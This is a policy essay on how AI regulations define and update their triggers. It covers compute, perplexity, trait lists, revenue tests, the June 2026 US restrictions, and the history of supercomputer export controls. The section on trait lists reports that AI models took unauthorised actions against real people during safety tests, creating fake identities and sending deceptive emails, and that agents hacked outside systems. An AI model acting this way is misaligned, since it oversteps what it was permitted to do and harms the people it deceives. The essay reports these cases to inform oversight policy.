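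Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Pre-training improves prediction directly, while reinforcement learning rewards finished tasks and can make a model much better at writing attack code without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Under a perplexity limit, a company could therefore stop pre-training just short of the limit and use the rest of its compute for reinforcement learning.

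A company can easily game a capability limit because it only has to make its model score worse. For example, it could halve the probability that its model gives to every token and spread the other half evenly over the whole vocabulary. This would nearly double the model's perplexity without changing its first choice of word. An evaluator could undo such a crude trick, but would have to suspect it first.

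Perplexity also does not directly measure what the limits are meant to address. Models can be compared with people because the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 how well people guess the next letter of English text. But a model's advantage over people at guessing text does not show how much better it is at chemistry or persuasion. Perplexity might work as an early filter, for the same reasons as compute, but Kaplan's objections make it a poor basis for deciding which models are safe to release.

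### Lists of dangerous traits

Lawmakers can also list the traits they fear instead of relying on measurement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait, and would pause advanced AI development. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that existing models have such traits.

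Covering current models may be partly the intention of a bill that aims to stop advanced development, but it would be a serious fault in a review trigger, and any list of traits is prone to it. A trait is either present or absent, while real abilities come in degrees and spread from the best models to ordinary ones. For example, a law might require review of any model that "deceives people in order to complete a task". In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions that targeted real people and organisations. Nolan reports that these included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. Lawyers could argue for years about whether those actions meet the law's description, and a scored test would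 at least give them a number to refer to.

In November Casar said a priority was a narrower ban covering only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. That would shorten the list to one trait, but engineers already use AI to write code for the next model, so lawmakers would still have to specify how much of the work the AI must do for the ban to apply.

### Company size

California, New York and Illinois attach a $500 million revenue test to their heavier duties. The test measures whether a company can afford compliance, not how dangerous its AI is, but it is the easiest of these measures to check because companies already keep audited accounts.

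Revenue is a late measure, however. California's SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliated companies, so a developer that earns $400 million in 2027 and $4 billion in 2028 would not become a large developer until January 2029. Some developers may also have powerful models and almost no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised money in 2025 at a reported valuation of $32 billion without having sold a product. Research spending would have been a better measure for such a firm. Inflation also lowers the $500 million threshold in real terms. At 3% a year, $500 million will buy in ten years what about $370 million buys today.

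In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a broader case for company-based triggers, arguing that regulation should apply to the developer instead of the individual model, based on a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development. Much of the risk comes from how a company works, including how it secures its weights and what it does with models it never releases. Events in 2026 support this. OpenAI's agents hacked outside systems during testing, and an unreleased model was involved, so a trigger that applies at release would have come too late.

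A company trigger that covered everything a large developer builds would also include small distilled models, which may fall below any compute threshold. The three state laws instead apply the revenue test on top of the compute test, so revenue can exempt companies from the heavier duties but cannot bring in a model that falls below the compute threshold.

A trigger based only on company size can miss a small firm that builds something dangerous, for instance by modifying an open-weight model, and would also burden a large firm whose models are harmless. Bommasani and colleagues judged generic company-level thresholds generally undesirable in the present AI market. These are good reasons to combine company size with another trigger.

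### The June 2026 restrictions

In June 2026 the US government restricted two companies' models without publishing any test. On 12 June a Commerce Department letter required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. It announced this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Ten days before the letter, the president had signed the order that disclaims any mandatory preclearance.

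The government did not publish the letter or its reasons for sending it. Officials call these "is-informed" letters, and they are normally private, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Commerce had often used them to stop chip sales to particular buyers, but it had never used one this broadly.

Anthropic said that the letter did not specify a concern, and that it understood the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. If so, the trigger was a weakness in the model's safeguards rather than its capability. By Anthropic's account, the demonstration found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find, and applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that view, and the government gave no public account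 of its own. But if no developer can make its safeguards perfect, as Anthropic also argued, then a trigger that any narrow bypass sets off would cover every model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the legal basis for the Commerce Department's directive as novel. Commerce relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet required a licence for every foreign person worldwide. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, although it had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

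Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so at the government's request and said the arrangement should not "become the long-term default". A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This is a kind of threshold based on one company's model, but nobody said publicly which of Mythos's abilities counted or how close to them a model had to come. OpenAI assessed that GPT-5.6 did not reach the "critical" level in its safety framework.

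On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and lifted the controls on both models about three weeks after imposing them. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security problems proactively. OpenAI got approval for a broad launch on 8 July.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps in effect turned the voluntary framework into licensing, because every developer has now seen what can happen to one that displeases the government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, also calls it a de facto licensing regime. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University effectively agrees. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, cites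 her view that companies cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, since OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials before Anthropic switched off its models. But an arrangement with 20 approved customers goes beyond a courtesy preview, and the approval in July worked like a permit.

An official's order cannot go out of date the way a numerical threshold does, because someone makes a new decision each time. Bail-in under the Voting Rights Act had the same advantage, but it required a court to find a constitutional violation first. In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted without a prior court finding, on grounds that only it had seen, and developers could not know in advance which models would qualify. That may be tolerable in an emergency, but it gives companies nothing to plan around and Congress no record for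 judging whether officials treated similar models alike. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts when that happens.

### An early filter followed by a test

The table sets these triggers beside training compute.

| Trigger | What it measures | When the answer is available | Who can check it | What makes it age |
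|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Scale of training | Mostly before training | Officials with the developer's records | Better methods, distillation |
| Capability test | A particular dangerous skill | Once a model exists, most reliably near release | Anyone with the tasks and the model; few people if the test is classified | Saturation, leaked tasks |
| Perplexity | General skill at predicting text | During training | Anyone with the model's probabilities and unseen text | Progress through reinforcement learning |
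| Listed traits | Presence of an ability | Once a model exists | Depends on the definition | The trait becomes common |
| Company revenue | Ability to bear the cost | After the year ends | Officials, from accounts | Inflation, company growth |
| Official order | Whatever the official considers | When the order arrives | Nobody outside, if unpublished | Changes of officials or policy |

A law can use an early measure, such as compute, to decide which models officials test, and then use the test results to decide which models face heavier duties. Heim defended compute mainly for the first purpose. In a hypothetical year, developers release 200 models, ten of them dangerous. A compute threshold selects 40 models, including nine of the dangerous ones. The test identifies eight of those nine and wrongly flags three harmless models. The agency runs 40 tests instead of the 200 needed to test every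 model, and 11 models face a waiting period instead of the 40 that would face one under the compute threshold alone. Two dangerous models avoid the waiting period, one because it fell below the threshold and one because the test missed it.

Two dangerous models still get through, and errors add up this way in any two-stage design. The one the filter missed is the greater problem, because nobody tested it. The agency's records would list eight dangerous models caught and no known misses. If efficient training moves more dangerous models below the line each year, the filter could miss more of them while those records stay just as good.

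A developer's size could serve as a second trigger. A company that spends more than a set amount on AI research would submit all its strong models for review, including distilled ones that fall below the compute threshold. This would catch many models that the compute threshold misses, but not a dangerous model from a small firm, and it would require more tests.

Even without that, the work is considerable. A team that spends 30 days on each model finishes about 12 a year, so 40 models need four teams with scarce skills. Forty is realistic, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 37 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP until the end of 2028. Their relative threshold, a tenth of the largest training run, would need only two teams but would miss more. In the imaginary year, 29 of the 40 models are tested and their developers have no further duty. If those developers only have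 to give notice and access, and can keep preparing the launch during the test, the burden on them is small. If the law bars release until the test is over, the filter becomes a form of prior approval, and its errors matter much more.

The filter and the test also both need updating, for different reasons. The filter becomes less accurate as training methods improve, and the test stops distinguishing between models once most of them score near the maximum. An agency that replaces its test tasks every year but never updates the filter will end up testing the wrong models, even if the tests are excellent.

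For Executive Order 14409, a public filter would solve the problem that companies cannot tell whether they are near the threshold. The government could announce that it wants to see every model above a stated amount of compute, or from any developer above a stated size, and keep the hacking tasks secret. Developers would know when to come forward but not how to predict the result. The filter would not settle how they could contest that result. The NSA could also publish old tasks, along with models' scores, once the tasks have saturated and the software flaws in them have been fixed. Outsiders would then learn, a year or two late, whether the threshold had been sensible.

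## Computer export controls, an earlier trigger based on computing power

From the early 1990s, American firms needed a licence to sell fast computers to many countries, because the government feared that buyers would use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes or track submarines. Like Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act, the rule required prior approval, but officials repeatedly raised the computing-power threshold, so its history shows how much frequent revision can achieve.

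### How the line moved

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control exports of the ten or so fastest computers, which they listed by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a rating called composite theoretical performance (CTP), which measures what a computer's processors could do at top speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An operation on 64-bit numbers counts in full, and one on less precise 32-bit numbers counts as two-thirds. When processors share a memory, the first counts in full and each of the others as three-quarters, so a computer with eight 1,000-MTOPS processors is rated at 6,250 MTOPS. Officials could calculate the rating from a specification sheet without running a program.

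In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and until 2000 the computing-power threshold was lower for military buyers there than for civilian ones. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress, traces most of the changes to the controls.

| Date | Line (MTOPS) | Buyers it applied to |
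|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Most countries, with stricter conditions for riskier ones |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in Tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in Tier 3 |

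These are the dates when presidents or officials announced the thresholds, and the regulations sometimes came later. For example, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) put the August 2000 figure into force in October.

Ordinary commercial computers passed one threshold after another. By early 1993 the workstation maker Silicon Graphics was building desktop-class machines above 195 MTOPS, and an employee challenged President Clinton about it when he visited the company. By 2002 a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips reached 190,000 MTOPS, and the administration reportedly chose its new threshold so that exporters could sell it. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 threshold.

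The Tier 3 threshold stayed the same for three and a half years after January 1996, then rose 27-fold in 30 months, so officials were catching up for much of the period.

### The gap method

Raising the threshold whenever exporters complain gives no basis for deciding where it should be. In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a Stanford study of where to set it from the computer scientist Seymour Goodman and two colleagues. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) argued that a threshold is defensible only if it falls in a gap between two bounds.

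The lower bound is the fastest computer that countries of concern can get despite export controls, because they can build it themselves or because nobody can track its sale. Goodman's team called a machine uncontrollable if it was small and cheap, if thousands were in use, if dealers sold it, or if owners could upgrade it without the maker's help. A customer could buy a small version of the Silicon Graphics Challenge server below the threshold and add processors later without anyone knowing. The team assumed that a model like this became uncontrollable about two years after its launch. That put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, about three times the threshold then in force.

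The upper bound is the least computing power that an important military use requires. The team asked the people who ran military programs for the least powerful machine that would do the job. One group of uses, including the development of acoustic sensors, began at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including detailed military weather forecasts, began at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore exempt the machines nobody could control, with very little loss of control over important military uses. Raising it to 10,000 would end control over the first group of uses and add few sales, since makers had sold only small numbers of such machines.

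The team expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, so they urged a review at least once a year. They observed that the government tended to delay reviews until industry pressure built up.

The January 1996 threshold was 7,000 for civilian buyers, the top of the recommended range. For military buyers it was 2,000, half the level the study had called uncontrollable. Officials could not explain the military figure when the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later asked about it, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998).

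The auditors also found no empirical evidence for the study's claim that certain machines were uncontrollable, and noted that it had not assessed what China or Russia could do with them. They found that the few Japanese and European competitors worked under similar controls, so Tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere. These criticisms weaken the study's numbers more than its method. The GAO measured supply from foreign makers, whereas Goodman's team worried about American machines leaking out through dealers and resale. Nobody had counted those leaks, but there were some, including 17 American computers that a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained illegally.

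The gap between the bounds tends to close over time. The lower bound rises as chips improve, while the upper bound for any given task drifts down because better software does the same work with less computing. Only new and more demanding uses push the upper bound back up. Once the lower bound passes the upper one, no threshold works, because any threshold low enough to deny the use is too low to enforce. By 1995 this had already happened for the design of a basic nuclear weapon and for much codebreaking. The team repeated the exercise in 1998, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, and judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They struggled to name a vital use that a rival was otherwise capable of and that needed more computing power than rivals could get.

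Officials then kept raising the threshold, based mainly on which computers were already on sale. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the case for moving from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS rested on the availability of such computers. Availability is only half of Goodman's method, and it can only justify raising the threshold.

The method carries over to AI, with open-weight models setting the lower bound. If anyone can download a model with a certain hacking ability, withholding approval from closed models with the same ability does not keep it from attackers. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months, so the lower bound would rise quickly. The upper bound would be the weakest model that gives an attacker serious help. Testing a model may still help defenders prepare even when attackers can get something similar, so notice and testing may be worth requiring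 below the lower bound, where withholding approval is pointless.

### The waiting period that Congress added

Congress did not trust the administration's decisions to relax the threshold. In November 1997, after news of the Russian sale and of an American computer at a Chinese military institute, it set a threshold in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998. Section 1211 required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If a reviewing department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, but only after sending Congress a report on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security, and then waiting 180 days.

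The required wait delayed each increase in the notification level. President Clinton reported in July 1999 that the level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS. On 1 February 2000, as that increase took effect, the administration announced the next one, to 12,500. That took effect on 14 August, and 16 days later the administration announced another. The licensing threshold could change immediately, as the GAO reported of the 28,000 figure, so for months at a time exporters had to give notice of machines that no longer needed a licence.

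At first the burden was small. The president's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, had warned of a "bureaucratic logjam", but the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* cites Commerce testimony that firms were exporting only about two affected computers a week. But the act also required officials to check computers after delivery, and these inspections piled up. By January 2002 about 700 checks were outstanding, some on computers no longer advanced enough to need control.

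Exporters supported a shorter wait, which was discussed at a U.S. Senate hearing, and in October 2000 Congress cut it to 60 days. Under the U.S. Code, days after Congress has adjourned for good don't count, so the wait can be longer for a report sent late in a session. The January 2002 increase in the threshold took effect in about two months.

The delay might have been worthwhile if it had produced better reasons, but after the 2006 change, GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) still found that the president's report did not fully address what the act required. Congress had given itself time to object but no way to require a proper analysis.

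Section 1211 also delayed only increases in the threshold, which cost exporters sales. If a legislature applied the same delay to every change in an AI threshold, dangerous models would remain outside review during the wait whenever the threshold had to fall to keep covering the same capability.

### Why the measure itself had to go

By 2006 the MTOPS measure itself was the problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula counted low-precision operations, which cheap chips could by then do in bulk for video and sound. This overstated the chips' scientific performance by up to a factor of two. The formula also rated clusters of ordinary chips as equal to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and mattered more for weapons work.

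The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only 64-bit arithmetic and weights it by type of machine:

adjusted peak performance = weight × peak 64-bit operations per second

The measure multiplies a computer's peak speed by a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second), which a vector machine reached at a peak of about 0.83 teraflops and other machines at 2.5. Every computer below the old threshold was also below the new one. The Bureau expected licence applications to fall by about 90%, or six fewer in six months.

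This reform took more than a decade. Goodman's team warned in 1995 that CTP was getting worse at distinguishing the machines worth controlling. Around 2001 the GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, each called for abandoning it. Replacing it was difficult because every alternative raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The 1997 act also named CTP in its text, so it was unclear whether officials could drop the measure without Congress. In January 2001 President Clinton recommended repealing the computer provisions because he saw no meaningful standard to replace MTOPS, but the House voted against repeal in 2003 by 217 to 207.

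Frequent revision probably prolonged the delay. Between July 1999 and January 2002, officials raised the Tier 3 line five times. Each increase addressed the exporters' immediate complaint and reduced the pressure to answer the harder question of what the number measured. The voting formula failed because nobody updated it, but the MTOPS line lost its connection to the danger even though officials revised it often. An agency that reviews an AI trigger every year could make the same mistake if it considers only the number and not what it measures.

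Regulators who frequently revise a main threshold can also overlook smaller thresholds that depend on it. Export rules required 30 days' notice to Congress before certain computer sales to military buyers in states that supported terrorism, but exempted machines of 500 MTOPS or less. After 1998 the national-security controls began at 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption covered nothing. The Bureau admitted in 2006 that it had "repeatedly overlooked" the figure. The empty exemption did no harm, but a forgotten number that erred in the other direction could have exempted everything.

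The Bureau could at least change its rules quickly, because export control counts as a foreign affairs function, which the law exempts from public comment. A domestic AI regulator would normally not have this exemption.

### Chips built to fit under the line

The 2006 formula did not count low-precision arithmetic, which modern AI mostly uses. The Commerce Department therefore needed another measure when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if the result was 4,800 or more and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992, and its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

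Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second and its computing speed unchanged. In 2023 it added the H800, a similarly modified version of the faster H100, and both chips were legal. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The rule was easy to escape because it applied only when both of two conditions were met. A designer can avoid such a rule by cutting either number, and will cut the one that customers value least. The heavier duties in California's SB 53 also depend on two conditions, training compute and revenue, but few companies would give up revenue to avoid a safety framework.

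In October 2023 the department dropped the link-speed condition, so a performance score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It added a test of performance density, meaning performance divided by chip area, to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many small chips. It also required exporters to give 25 days' notice for data-centre chips in a band below the licence thresholds. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, below the 2,400 at which the notice band began for a chip of its density.

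The H20 had about 85% less computing performance than the H100, so the rule did have an effect. But the rule did not measure memory speed, which matters a great deal when a model is answering users, as opposed to being trained, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had said in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around the line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025, under the next administration. That requirement named the H20 and also covered any other chip that matched its memory or link speed.

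That summer the administration agreed to license the H20. It had already dropped a January 2025 rule that would have extended export controls to the weights of AI models. In January 2026 the department said it would review applications to sell China more powerful chips case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if they had a performance score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualified, with a score of about 15,800 and memory speed of about 4,800 gigabytes a second, although it has more than six times the computing performance of the H20. This time the line moved because the government changed its mind about what the controls should do, not because technology had advanced, and a chip designer could not have predicted that from any formula.

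A product designed to fall just within a rule's limits undermines the rule more when its maker gives up less to get there. Cutting the A800's link speed by a third hurt customers somewhat, but far less than the rule's drafters had intended. With a single threshold on training compute, the sacrifice can be even smaller. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP uses 1% less compute than California's threshold and avoids every duty the threshold triggers. The heavier those duties are, the stronger the incentive to stay below it.

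## Writing the rule for updating the trigger

Between 1991 and 2002, American officials raised the export threshold for computers seven times. Congress left the Voting Rights Act's formula unchanged from 1975 until the Supreme Court struck it down. Both triggers stopped matching the dangers they were meant to identify. The export officials could act quickly but looked mostly at which computers were on sale. Congress had plenty of evidence about voting in 2006 but no politically safe way to use it.

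Whoever drafts an AI trigger must therefore decide who may change the threshold, on what evidence, how often and in which direction, and what happens if they do nothing. How often the threshold is updated matters more than it did for the older rules. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year over the past decade. At fourfold growth, a threshold meant to sit just below the largest models would be too low by a factor of 16 after two years and 64 after three.

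### Expiry and renewal

Preclearance had an end date, so it had to be renewed repeatedly, but Congress updated the formula only in the first two renewals. An end date makes a legislature decide whether to keep a law, but the legislature can renew the law without reviewing its formula. Once the House had defeated the amendments in 2006, members who thought the figures were stale could only vote to keep those figures or let preclearance lapse.

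An AI bill could repeat this much sooner. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would end its transparency duties three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them. From January 2028, the Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would send Congress yearly recommendations for updating the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". When deciding whether to renew the duties, Congress would then have current advice on the definitions, which it lacked in 2006. But the Center's own legal basis would also end after three years, so its staff might be leaving when Congress needed them.

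Drafters can avoid this choice between the old number and no law at all by making only the number expire, while the duties continue. After a stated date, a default written into the law would replace the old number unless somebody had chosen a better one. The default should be inconvenient enough that both the agency and the companies want a proper decision. If a federal law that can expire also overrides state laws, the override should end on the same day as the duties. Otherwise developers could end up with neither federal nor state rules.

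### Power for an executive body

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware. It may also add benchmarks and other indicators.

The procedure is fairly quick. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either body then has three months to block the act and can extend that period by three more. The Commission holds this power for five years from August 2024, and the term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

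The Commission has not used its power to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported for the news service MLex in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models then looked likely to exceed the threshold within months. The Commission is not known to have promised a change since.

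There are decent reasons to hesitate. The Commission could not enforce the rules for these models until August 2026, and a company that had just spent a year preparing for them could fairly complain if the Commission then exempted it. It is also unclear whether the line should move up or down. The Center for Data Innovation points out that Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which suggests a higher line. The Act's concern with systemic risk suggests a lower one, because training methods keep improving.

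The Commission should have to make those arguments in public. The phrase "when necessary" lets it leave the trigger unchanged without ever deciding to or explaining why. A duty to publish a decision every year, with reasons, would be a small burden, and companies, governments and researchers could then check the reasons even when the decision was "no change".

### A review that only recommends

California's legislature kept the power to decide whether to update SB 53's definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions still fit the technology and send the legislature its recommendations. It has to consider federal and international thresholds and input from academics, companies and open-source developers. Under the law, it should also favour definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that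 let developers know early whether the law applies to them.

Each preference is sensible, but no measure satisfies all of them. Developers know their compute early, but outsiders can hardly verify it. Capability test results are easier for outsiders to verify but come later. The Department will have to rank the preferences without help from the statute.

An earlier version of SB 53 had a stronger update clause, which let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Amendments removed that power, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis (2025). Other amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. The committee listed all these changes as ways of narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

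Without that power, even good advice takes effect slowly. If the Department recommends a new line in January 2027, the legislature still has to pass a bill, and California bills normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the new line would apply from January 2028. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs would by then be four times the size of those the Department studied.

In their November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues count which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. They write that acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies while waiting may leave society exposed, and they see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Non-binding advice suits that aim because the state learns something each year without committing itself to anything, but it is less suitable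 if the later laws are never passed. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that prefers SB 53 to its vetoed predecessor, argues in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

On 18 November, California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), so the definition may soon be used for more than reporting. A definition that is good enough to decide who publishes a report may not be good enough to decide who must meet a mandatory standard.

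A legislature can keep control of the trigger without neglecting it by letting updates take effect unless it rejects them. For military base closures, an independent commission's list took effect unless Congress rejected the entire list within 45 days, so members could not remove only their own districts' bases. An AI law could treat recommended thresholds the same way. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead require Congress to approve each change. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition to replace the bill's 10^26 threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

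### Automatic indexing

A threshold can also come to cover different cases without anyone deciding to change it. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, a large merger triggers a review. Companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the deal. Congress kept the main threshold for the value of a deal at $15 million until 2000. Prices tripled over those years, so by 2000 the threshold was equivalent to about $5 million in 1976 dollars. Companies filed about 1,500 notifications in fiscal year 1991 and more than 4,900 in 2000, though a merger boom accounts for part of the increase.

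In 2000 Congress raised the line to $50 million and ordered the FTC to adjust it every year from 2005 in line with gross national product, a measure of the country's total income. The figure for 2026 is $133.9 million. The FTC calculates each new figure and publishes it, with no vote or argument about the right level. The line can also fall, as it did from $65.2 million to $63.4 million in 2010 and from $94 million to $92 million in 2021, each time after a recession.

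The index keeps the threshold in proportion to the economy, but it also carries forward any mistake in the starting figure. Nobody has to check whether the deals below the threshold are harmless. The economist Thomas Wollmann found in a 2019 paper that after the jump to $50 million, investigations of the newly exempt deals almost stopped, and mergers between direct competitors became more common among them.

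Indexing suits the dollar thresholds in AI laws. If SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold were indexed to national output, and output grew by 5% a year, the threshold would reach about $814 million in ten years without new legislation. Compute thresholds are harder to index, because an index needs a figure that a neutral body publishes on schedule and that the regulated companies cannot influence. No official series tracks the efficiency of training methods, and plausible estimates of the gains differ by a factor of 25 after three years.

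New York nearly indexed its compute threshold to chip prices by accident. Its RAISE Act originally defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. At the rental price Heim assumed in 2024, 10^26 operations cost about $125 million. If that price halved, $100 million would buy 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test would in effect have raised the threshold by 60%. Further price drops would have raised it again, whether or not models had become safer. The legislature removed the cost test in March 2026.

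### A line that moves with the frontier

The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule for AI included a threshold that could rise as open-weight models improved. It required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the model was less powerful than the best open-weight model. Restricting a closed model's weights achieves little if a foreign buyer can download a better model. The exemption never came into use, because no known open-weight model had passed 10^26 operations when the rule appeared. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

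The idea resembles the lower bound that Goodman's team proposed for computer exports. It makes sense for a rule meant to deny something to rivals, but less sense for review before release. If open models trail the leaders by six to seven months, as Epoch AI estimated for hacking ability, closed models that trail by more than that would never face review, even though officials might learn something useful by testing them. A company could also raise the threshold for everyone by publishing one strong open model.

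Kumar and Manning studied a relative threshold set at one tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. An agency whose teams each review 12 models a year would need one team for 6 models and three for 35.

The table applies this rule over one year, assuming that the largest run grows fourfold and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold.

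| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (FLOP) | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Line at one tenth | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Compute needed to match a year 1 model at the line | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Strongest exempt model, measured by year 1 methods | 5 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |

A model trained with 10^26 FLOP needs review in the first year but not in the second, although it is just as dangerous. The last row shows a worse problem, which is that a developer in year 2 could skip review by training a model just under the line, and that model would be more capable than the most powerful one in the world a year earlier. Even if officials had found the earlier model dangerous, the trigger would not prompt them to review the new one.

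To know where the line is, an agency would also have to collect developers' compute totals in confidence. One unusual run could move the line for everybody. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP while nobody else had passed 5 × 10^26, the line would jump to 5 × 10^26 and no longer cover any other developer. Basing the line on the second-ranked developer's largest run would prevent that.

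A fixed capability floor would cover the exempt models. Any model that reaches a stated level on a stated test would remain subject to review, regardless of its compute or how common that level has become. The floor can use old tests. A benchmark on which the best models score 98% cannot reliably rank them, but it still shows whether a model has reached the level that caused concern two years ago, provided that developers have not trained on the tasks.

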